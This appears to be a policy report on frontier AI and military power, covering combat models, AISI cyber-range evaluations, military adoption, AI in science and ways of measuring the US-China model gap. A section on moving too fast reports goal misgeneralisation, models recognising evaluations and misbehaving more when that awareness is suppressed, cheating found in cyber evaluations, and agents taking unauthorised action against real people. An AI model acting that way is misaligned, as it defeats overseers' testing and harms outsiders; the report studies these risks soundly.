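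The square law holds only when units on both sides can aim directly at each other. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) sets out a linear law for indirect fire and for ancient combat with hand weapons, where strength is quality multiplied by numbers, not numbers squared. By that law, the jets would have 2,700 points to the drones' 950. Jets that could shoot from beyond the drones' range would be closer to the linear case and might win easily. The same paper warns that weather, mistakes, equipment failures and luck can all make real results differ from those Lanchester's equations predict.

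#### Hiding against finding

RAND's team expects the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken, because AI can help forces to hide as well as to find each other. AI can combine satellite images, radar and radio intercepts faster than any analyst, but it could also run swarms of decoys, fill the air with false radio traffic and time troop movements for when no satellite is overhead. The researchers call systems that do this "fog of war machines". People have usually organised military deception haphazardly, often relying on talented amateurs, whereas AI could plan it continuously.

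They support this with the computer science result that combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard. This means that no known method can always solve large cases exactly in a practical time, even with more computing power. Computers often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, however, so the result shows only that a finder can't count on perfect knowledge. The team's stronger point is that no model, however intelligent, can analyse information that its sensors never collected. How far this protects submarines is a separate question, because they can hide in the sea and are hard to imitate in large numbers.

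#### Central against local command

RAND's team expects mission command, the existing practice in which senior leaders set objectives and local units choose how to achieve them, to survive the adoption of AI. AI could in principle push armies towards one highly capable central planner or towards swarms that decide everything for themselves. But headquarters and forward units each know things that the other does not, and better reasoning at both levels does not change that.

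*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* uses the illustration of an officer named Shevchenko, who works with Ukraine's DELTA combat system. When AI suggests that some heat signatures may mark an artillery staging point, she requests a strike while analysts at headquarters are still studying the wider picture. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, recommends replacing large headquarters staffs, which follow a model about 200 years old, with smaller ones that use AI agents. This is partly because China plans to disrupt American decision networks and large central staffs are vulnerable. These are jobs for general models, but so far the case for using them rests more on illustrations and staff design than on trials.

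#### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Cyberattackers now have the advantage because they need to find only one flaw, while defenders have to protect everything. RAND's team thinks AI could begin to reverse this by helping programmers write software with far fewer flaws. But AI systems also become targets, and an intruder who took over a network's AI security monitor would gain control of much else.

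Based on these findings, the team recommends that American forces use AI in ways that "leverage mass, deception, mission command, and cyber resilience". Mass depends mainly on factories and narrow systems, while general models could contribute more to the other three. The team also warns that armed forces that only add AI to their present methods will lose to those willing to reorganise.

### Measured ability in cyber operations

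Cyber operations provide the best measurements of what frontier models add, because evaluators can build a network and measure how far a model gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a simulated company network of about 20 machines called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps from first look to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete run by any model. AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview the next month, for *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an attack on an industrial control system.

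| Model | "The Last Ones": complete runs out of 10 | "Cooling Tower": complete runs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 (average of 16 steps) | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 (average of 22 steps) | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 | 0 |

Ten runs are too few to rank models that score close together. Two equally able models could score 3 and 6 out of 10, and GPT-5.5 had scored 2 out of 10 when AISI first tested it, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Progress since the previous generation is clearer, as the best models could barely manage beginners' exercises two years before these tests.

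The conditions favoured the attacker. Each model began with access to the network, and AISI had directed it to attack. There were no human defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but AISI cannot say whether the model could break into well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, because models may soon complete every range that lacks them. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a score is reliable only if someone has checked how the model got it.

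Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares Mythos Preview with other models across about fifteen sets of tests in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months, on tests that mostly measure the ability to turn a flaw into a working attack, which Epoch treats as separate from finding the flaw.

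The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Among 21 organisations, many of which had used Mythos Preview to check their software, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use for this work, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. At curl, a heavily checked piece of open-source software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that the model was better than the tools his team had already used.

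A defence ministry needs to know whether a cheaper or older model would do instead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese models that anyone can download. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse. A full attempt cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, against about $85 with Opus 4.6. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but that would help only if V4-Pro occasionally succeeded. On long attacks, the best models can therefore do something that others currently cannot do at any price.

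These results qualify RAND's hope that AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers. Better-written code would protect future systems, but companies and armed forces still run enormous amounts of old code. Whoever first has a model that can find flaws in that code has an opportunity to attack or to defend. The National Security Agency's use of Mythos on American military networks is an example of defence. A successful break-in adds to military power only if a commander can use it, for example to blind an air-defence system at the right moment, and AISI's simulations did not test that.

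### AI in recent operations

Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes the largest known military use of AI. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the war on Iran and used AI tools to combine intelligence, help prioritize targets and assemble strike packages (the groups of aircraft and weapons for a raid). At least part of this work involved a frontier model, since American forces were using Claude in Iran. The article also lists operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela.

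The number of targets is weak evidence of how much the model added, because the United States could have struck thousands of targets without AI, as it did in earlier wars. Estimating the model's contribution would require comparing how long similar staffs took with and without the tools, and how many of their targets were correct. CSIS writes that AI can cut decision times from days to minutes, but a faster decision helps only if the aircraft are ready and the target is correct.

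Public evidence about China's armed forces mostly concerns plans and purchases, such as the procurement of DeepSeek models that Anthropic pointed to. *Off Target*, a CNAS working paper, describes the People's Liberation Army (PLA) as looking to integrate large language models across its command and intelligence systems. The most specific example is in The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, which cites analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that DeepSeek has become part of the PLA's work to modernise military healthcare. Healthcare is very different from choosing targets, but the example shows the PLA putting a language model into its own institutions, and secrecy could easily hide more advanced uses.

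*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, RAND, 2026) identifies integration as the key to "intelligentization", the PLA's term for rebuilding its forces around AI. Chinese officers therefore face the same problem as American ones in using available models to make their forces fight better.

### How long adoption takes

Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, set out in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), holds that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers required a great deal of both money and change, so very few navies mastered them. Innovations that are expensive but easy to absorb tend to favour states that are already powerful. Innovations that are cheap but require deep reorganisation can endanger those states,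 because newer or more flexible organisations may adopt them first.

For most forces, frontier models seem closer to the second kind. Training one is extremely expensive, but access costs little compared with a warship, and using it well may require changes to staffs, procedures and career paths. If so, the established military powers have reason to worry even if their own companies build the best models.

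Many of the people OpenAI interviewed for Pruet's paper said adoption was the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, said that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", and compared armed forces to someone sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. Another expert blamed a "visceral belief gap", meaning officers had heard about the technology but had not used it enough to believe in it.

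The Cipher Brief argues that a three-to-six-month lead in AI models is "effectively meaningless" in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI. Anthropic estimated that absorption takes weeks. Neither supports its figure with data on how long past adoptions took.

Both could be right about different units. A cyber team that already uses models on an approved network might switch to a better one within weeks, once security staff had checked it. Coordinating a swarm of drones, Anthropic's other example, would take weeks only if the drones, radio links and trained operators already existed. Claude's use in Iran is an intermediate case. The Pentagon took about a year at most to go from first using the model to using it in a war, and this was relatively easy because planning staffs already existed and the model helped with work they already did.

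Battlefield conditions may slow military use of these models further. OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access to its models only through the cloud, according to The Cipher Brief, so troops could not build them into weapons or sensors. An enemy who cut the connection would also cut off the model. In March, the US Army announced a project to make AI work when communications fail, but it is at an early stage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI programmes get stuck between a prototype and a system that people trust. They need clean data, clear authority and connections to old equipment not designed for AI.

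Estes also thinks that once models are "good enough", a three-month lead can quickly disappear if the other side is better at using them. Ruzic (2026) makes a stronger version of this argument in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*. He believes the American gap in military AI is institutional, and that scarcity pushes adversaries into choices that make their forces more lethal than the West's abundant procurement allows. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) agree in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that, on drones, the department has to keep changing its culture to become more agile.

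Model quality still matters. An organisation that is good at adoption gains more from a better model than one that is bad at it. A large enough improvement could also make adoption easier, since a model that can work with messy data and old software needs less preparation by its users. But because the gains from a better model depend on adoption, a state whose forces adopt AI slowly may gain more by speeding this up than by widening its lead in models.

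### The cost of moving too fast

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) examines the possible harms of this approach.

Armed forces have long dealt with unreliable software. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot missile battery to miss an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. Engineers can find such errors by following the program's rules, but a neural network has no comparable rules because its behaviour comes from up to trillions of numbers set during training.

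Misalignment is a different problem, in which a system pursues an objective other than the one its makers intended. CNAS gives the example of an AI agent trained to reach a coin in a computer game. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training, and when researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and kept going right. The agent was able to reach the coin but had learned the wrong goal. Making a targeting system with this fault more capable might only make it better at finding the wrong targets.

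Such faults can survive testing. In some tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more often when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. War is also full of deception and surprise, so it is likely to present situations that no test included. Developers usually train models to be honest and harmless, but military work can require secrecy and force, though only with proper authority.

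CNAS admits that the worst behaviour has appeared in contrived experiments and that models have behaved better in ordinary use. But AISI has since found, during a routine cyber evaluation, that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Cyber work is also where frontier models have their clearest military value, and a cyber unit would be tempted to give them the internet access that makes such behaviour dangerous.

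Mass fielding makes this worse. A thousand drones or agents running the same model share its faults and may all fail in the same situation, whereas a poorly trained pilot endangers only one aircraft. An enemy who discovered that situation could create it. Lanchester's law assumes that units fight independently, so a shared fault could erase the advantage of numbers all at once.

CNAS expects trust to replace capability as the main limit on military AI, and thinks the decisive edge will go to whoever can field systems they can rely on. It recommends running exercises that assume a model is working against its operators, and buying from at least two independent developers so that one model can check another. Such testing takes time, which is another reason to doubt that forces could safely field new abilities in weeks. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic makes it harder to buy from independent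 developers, because it leaves fewer leading models to choose from.

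## What frontier models add to scientific and weapons research

A faster way of making discoveries could improve a state's industry and every weapon it builds afterwards, whereas a better weapon helps only in the battles it suits. Pruet and colleagues argue that general advances in technology have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for merchant ships that let navigators work out their longitude. It soon allowed European navies to reach countries that had been safe from them.

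They list four fields in which research could upset the military balance:

- materials, where coatings that absorb radar and infrared would make aircraft and ships harder to find;
- sensing, where large numbers of magnetic detectors could make submarines easier to find;
- cryptanalysis, or code-breaking, where a new algorithm could expose encrypted messages;
- energy storage, where denser batteries would let drones operate for longer.

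A discovery in one of these fields can help in another. Superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance from a submarine's metal hull, but they need severe cooling. A material that superconducts at higher temperatures would make them more practical. Researchers are using generative AI to look for such materials, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Frontier models have also tended to improve at mathematics, coding and other tasks together, so the first developer to pass one capability threshold may be the first to pass many.

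A discovery gives a state a relative advantage only while its rival can't use it. Scientists usually publish, and rivals can read their work. The military argument therefore depends on discoveries that a state keeps secret or turns into equipment sooner. AI could make secrecy easier, because outsiders might see little sign of an important result produced in a data centre. It could also shorten the life of a secret, because a rival might use its own model to find the same result. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, invented public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature, but a rival with a capable enough model might have discovered it sooner.

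### A century of undersea sensing in ten years

Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, reaching the level it would otherwise have reached in 2130.

They compare this with the Columbia class, twelve planned American submarines that will carry nuclear missiles and depend on being hard to detect. Robbin Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security: Beyond Weapons to the Foundations of Power*, notes that the navy plans to operate them until the 2080s. In the scenario, the science of 2130, about fifty years later than that, arrives before the last of the twelve is first deployed.

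The multiplication is correct, but the result depends entirely on the factor of ten, which the paper assumes rather than derives from any measurement. The scenario also assumes that the faster pace begins at once in 2030 and continues for a decade. Microsoft's chief executive has used the same factor in describing the company's goal of fitting the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25.

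Even if the science did advance that fast, submarines would not necessarily stop being a safe deterrent. A navy would still have to build the detectors, spread them across an ocean and keep them working, while its opponent used the same science to hide its submarines better.

### Testing and building as a bottleneck

A research programme runs ten times faster only if every stage of it does. Suppose that design and analysis take 60 per cent of a sensor programme's time, and that testing and building take the other 40 per cent. If AI makes design and analysis ten times faster and changes nothing else, a ten-year programme changes like this:

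- Design and analysis: 6 years becomes 0.6 years
- Testing and building: 4 years stays 4 years
- Total: 10 years becomes 4.6 years

The programme runs about 2.2 times faster. Under Amdahl's law, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, the whole runs 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. With *p* at 60 per cent, even an infinitely fast model would make the programme only 2.5 times faster. A tenfold gain would be possible only if design and analysis originally took at least 90 per cent of the time.

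AI could also shorten testing by picking better designs so that fewer tests fail, or by running robotic laboratories overnight. The table applies three assumptions to the undersea example, treating a typical programme's speed as that of the whole field.

| Assumption from 2030 | Overall pace | By 2040, science reaches the level once expected in | Level once expected in 2080 arrives in |
|---|---|---|---|
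| Every stage is ten times faster | 10 times | 2130 | 2035 |
| Only design and analysis are ten times faster | 2.2 times | 2052 | 2053 |
| The same, and testing and building take half as long | 3.8 times | 2068 | 2043 |

Even the slowest of these would matter to a navy, because in 2040 the navy would face detectors it had expected in 2052. But it would have until the 2050s, rather than the 2030s, to prepare for the detectors it had expected in 2080.

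The same formula gives a rough estimate of the advantage of having the better model. Suppose one state's model makes design and analysis ten times faster, and its rival's weaker model makes them only five times faster. The first state's programme then runs 2.2 times faster than before and the rival's 1.9 times, a difference of about 13 per cent. If the rival also halves the time it spends on testing and building, its programme runs 3.1 times faster than before, overtaking the first state's. A ministry might well gain more from buying more test ranges than from buying a slightly better model.

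This calculation assumes that the weaker model can do the same work, only more slowly. If it cannot make some discoveries at all, just as the Chinese models that AISI tested could not complete some long cyberattacks, the stronger model is worth much more.

### Mathematics and code-breaking

Mathematics needs no sea trials or production lines, so Amdahl's law allows a very large speed-up. Models have produced some of their most striking results in this field. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported progress on ten long-standing open problems. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success.

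On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. This time it disclosed the number of attempts. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, it gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. If each family answers one problem, about 9 per cent of the problems led to published results. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

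It is still unclear how many of the results are correct. About 42 per cent of the main results come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and accepts that some of the rest may be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

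OpenAI found one such error within a day. A wrong sign had invalidated the argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others used, so the company withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) also reports that Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

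Checking has therefore become the slow stage. Experts can take months or years to accept a major result, and the writing sometimes makes their work harder. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, says a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Lean could remove much of this delay if models learn to write formal proofs for most of their results. People would still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the answer is useful.

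Most of these results have no obvious military use, and because OpenAI published them, Chinese and Russian mathematicians could read them on the same day as Americans. In cryptanalysis, however, a lead of even a few months could be valuable. An agency that finds a way to break a cipher has every reason to keep the method secret, and can try it immediately on messages it has already intercepted, without building a factory.

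There are early signs that models can contribute to cryptography research. Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on a search in which its Mythos Preview model found cryptographic weaknesses. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced new results in subjects including lattice cryptography. Lattices underlie several of the codes governments are adopting because they should withstand quantum computers. Neither report describes a model breaking a cipher that a government now relies on.

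A few weeks after the October release, OpenAI claimed a more surprising result, a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is a widely held assumption that no method can solve certain computing problems quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that the scientists who proposed it are among those OpenAI has asked to examine the proof. If the proof is correct, better algorithms may exist for many problems, but it would not by itself let anyone read encrypted messages.

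### Biology and the laboratory

Biology tests the bottleneck argument better, because a computer can suggest what a molecule does but someone has to check it in a laboratory. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had found what might be a new biological system in viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic's scientists had asked for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 AI agents searched DNA sequences for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The arrangement resembled CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists have turned into a tool for editing genes.

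Anthropic estimates that an experienced scientist could need weeks or months for such an analysis. But Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had studied the same system for four years and made the key finding more than a year earlier. The team had not published, but it had used Claude and shared important findings with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports Mestre's worry that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

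If Anthropic is right, its agents independently rediscovered in a day what specialists had found by slower methods, which is good evidence that AI can speed up searching. The case is much weaker evidence if Mestre's suspicion is right. Either way, nobody yet knows what the system does, and the 21-hour search did not shorten the experiments needed to find out.

Better numbers are available for protein design. In August Anthropic reported that Claude had designed binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. According to a summary by Enterprise DNA (2026), a training company, Claude produced 1,320 designs, and laboratory tests confirmed 354 of them, covering 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate was between 22 and 35 per cent, depending on the set-up, against a typical 10 to 15 per cent. On average a laboratory would test about four of Claude's designs for each success,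 instead of seven to ten. This is the kind of saving assumed in the last row of the table, where better designs shorten the testing.

One of Claude's protein designs bound its target much more tightly than the winner of an earlier open competition did when the same instrument measured both, according to SelectScience's *Carterra enables Anthropic's autonomous AI Protein Design Study*, a release from the instrument's maker. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes the results against another target, a synthetic protein, as weak.

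None of this was a controlled study. The typical success rate comes from other projects, which may have had harder targets, and Claude used existing design software. To isolate what the model added, researchers would have to give the same targets and software to human specialists, Claude and an older model, then test all the designs without knowing their source.

Such evidence is scarce in the laboratory sciences. The much-cited 2024 paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* claimed that a specialised AI tool had helped materials scientists at a large company discover 44 per cent more materials. In May 2025 MIT, where the author had been a doctoral student, said it had no confidence in the data. Pruet and colleagues, whose employer would benefit from favourable figures, concede that there are "very few measurements" of AI's effect on science.

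### Open-ended questions and wrong theories

Unlike mathematical problems and protein targets, much research begins without a clear test of success. A scientist has to choose the question, decide what evidence would settle it and notice when an approach has failed. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this part of the work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They recruited two teams of AI researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but had not yet made them public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The two teams then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

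The agents did all the engineering without help, but neither made substantial progress on its research question. The authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

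Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and may have preferred their own approaches. The researchers repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the failures were probably not specific to one model. Stronger models have appeared since. Even so, this was research on AI itself, which needs no wet laboratory, and the obstacle was judging what to do next. If such judgement takes up much of a scientist's time, AI can speed up a smaller share of a research programme than the time spent at a computer would suggest.

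In other studies, agents have beaten human experts at tasks scored by a fixed measure, such as training a small model as fast as possible. A weapons laboratory has some work like this and some that is much harder to score. An agent might do very well at reducing the weight of a casing, where a simulation can score each attempt, but badly at deciding which of five unproven ways of detecting a submarine to fund for a decade.

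Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who took part in the NeurIPS study, have separately argued that AI might slow science down. In the passage that Pruet and colleagues quote, they warn that if AI makes good predictions from incorrect theories, researchers may keep those theories for longer. Ancient astronomers who put the Earth at the centre, for example, could improve their forecasts of the planets by adding more circles to their model, and each improvement gave them less reason to look for a better model.

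This worry applies more to basic science than to weapons, since a navy may not care why its submarine detector works as long as it does. But a detector that has only learned patterns may fail when conditions change, and an enemy will try to change them with a new hull coating or a decoy. Engineers who understand the physics have a better chance of predicting which countermeasures will work.

### Governments' programmes for AI in science

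The US government has acted on the argument without waiting for better evidence. In November 2025 Donald Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy. The order compares the mission in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. It directs the department to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one American Science and Security Platform, with AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate research. The priority fields include critical materials, biotechnology, nuclear energy, quantum science and semiconductors, several of which overlap with the military fields that OpenAI's paper lists.

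The department says it wants to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Doubling is far less than a tenfold increase and close to what the bottleneck arithmetic gives when only design and analysis get faster. The order also requires the department to review its robotic laboratories and production facilities, which could speed up the rest of the work. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

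In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia national laboratories to use. These three laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons. Since the country's last full nuclear test, in 1992, they have judged the condition of the arsenal largely from simulations and smaller experiments. This work involves plenty of analysis that a model could help with, but a new warhead would still need plutonium parts, which only a working factory can make.

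China's Ministry of Science and Technology and its national science foundation started an AI for science programme in 2023. In August 2025, the State Council put science first among the six fields in its "AI Plus" plan, which aims to spread AI through the economy and government. China can also test and build at scale, so by the arithmetic above it could gain much from models that are behind the American ones.

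The European Commission published a strategy for AI in science in October 2025. It plans to pool computing power, data and talent through a body called RAISE, and to spend €600 million from the Horizon Europe research fund on giving scientists more access to computing power. Horizon Europe pays only for civilian research. A better battery or sensor from that research could still end up in a drone, but a defence ministry or a company would have to pay to put it there.

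## How the gap between states is measured

Governments pay for programmes like these partly to keep up with a rival, so they need a way to tell whether they are ahead or behind. In 2026, estimates of how far China's best AI models trailed America's ranged from almost nothing to nine months. Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things, and none of the usual indicators measures military power.

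### Ratings from public votes

The smallest estimate comes from Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into chess-style ratings. The *2026 AI Index Report*, an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026 and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

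The Next Web (2026) gives the two ratings: 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. On a chess-style scale, only the difference between two ratings matters. If the difference is *D*, the higher-rated model should win this share of votes:

1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

With a difference of about 40 points, voters would choose the American model 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two models were equal.

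The 2.7 per cent is 39 points divided by 1,464, and it means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the expected votes would stay the same but the percentage gap would drop to 1.6 per cent.

Sources also disagree about the starting point. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, writes that the Arena gap was 17 per cent in 2023. But Fortune (2026) reports that in May 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, a gap of over 30 per cent. The Next Web reports gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points across major benchmarks in that month, so Elbaum's figure may come from one of those. Converting the Arena ratings into expected shares of votes avoids the problem. GPT-4 would have won at least 85 per cent of its comparisons with the best Chinese model in 2023, so the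 fall to 56 per cent is large.

American companies also differ from one another by this much. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* puts OpenAI at 1,481, which is closer to ByteDance's score than to Anthropic's.

Arena measures which answers people prefer. Visitors choose the requests, so if two models can both handle most of them, their votes will split almost evenly even if only one could do something harder. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) describes an experiment in which Bloomberg Businessweek had seven American and Chinese models build a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly, but the cost ranged from $4.08 with an Alibaba model to $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, so the gap on this task was in price, with China ahead.

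A rating can badly mislead a defence ministry, as Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, shows. K3 reached the top of Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch in July, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. A week after the launch, the British and American governments' testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had asked K3 to write attacks using 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The most serious result was running code of the model's own choosing, which K3 never managed and the best American models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the American models.

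### Test scores

Most other benchmarks are sets of tasks with known answers. A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer distinguish between them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing body, published a good example in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table compares that Chinese model with Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

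| What the test asks for | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced high-school mathematics | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Graduate-level science answers | 91.4% | 92.9% |
| Repairs to real software | 75.3% | 89.6% |
| Programs rewritten in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% |
| Attacks built from known browser flaws | 21.4% | 57.2% |

The models look equal on the top two rows alone. CAISI also found that mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that GLM's developer had supplied, so the wording of the instructions affected these scores more than the choice of model did. Another advantage of the rewriting test is that CAISI wrote it and kept it private, so developers could not easily train their models on the answers.

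To combine such results, CAISI uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the difference between them. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. In its evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) scored that model at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. This 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds of success on any given task about 14 times higher.

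The practical effect of that gap depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro succeeds 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed more than 99 per cent of the time, a difference few users would notice. If V4 Pro succeeds 10 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 61 per cent of the time. Two people testing the same two models can therefore disagree about whether there is a gap if one uses easy tasks and the other uses hard ones.

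CAISI's total also reflects its choice of five equally weighted subjects: cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A cyber unit has little reason to count mathematics contests as a fifth of the result, and a materials laboratory might not count cyber operations at all.

### Months behind

Many people prefer to state the gap as a time lag. They take the follower's best model, find when the leader first had one as good, and count the months between the two. The result is easy to understand, but the published figures cover different groups of models and tasks.

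Epoch AI and AISI have compared open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best closed ones. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but a Chinese company could have a better model that it keeps closed. AISI's comparison is also based on cyber tasks, such as finding software flaws and analysing encryption (Dagens PS, *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*). In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) gives a later Epoch estimate for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 and warns that the lag could reach nine months.

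Other figures are judgements by people with inside information. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* quotes David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. The heads of national security policy at Anthropic and OpenAI gave estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a podcast from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute.

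| Who made the estimate | Lag | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | About 4 months | Open-weight models against closed ones |
| Epoch AI, reported by Ahmed | 6 to 7 months | GLM-5.3 |
| AISI, reported by NDTV | 4 to 7 months | Open-weight models, cyber tasks only |
| CAISI, May 2026 | About 8 months | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five subjects |
| CAISI, July 2026 | About 6 months; about 4 in cyber | GLM-5.2 |
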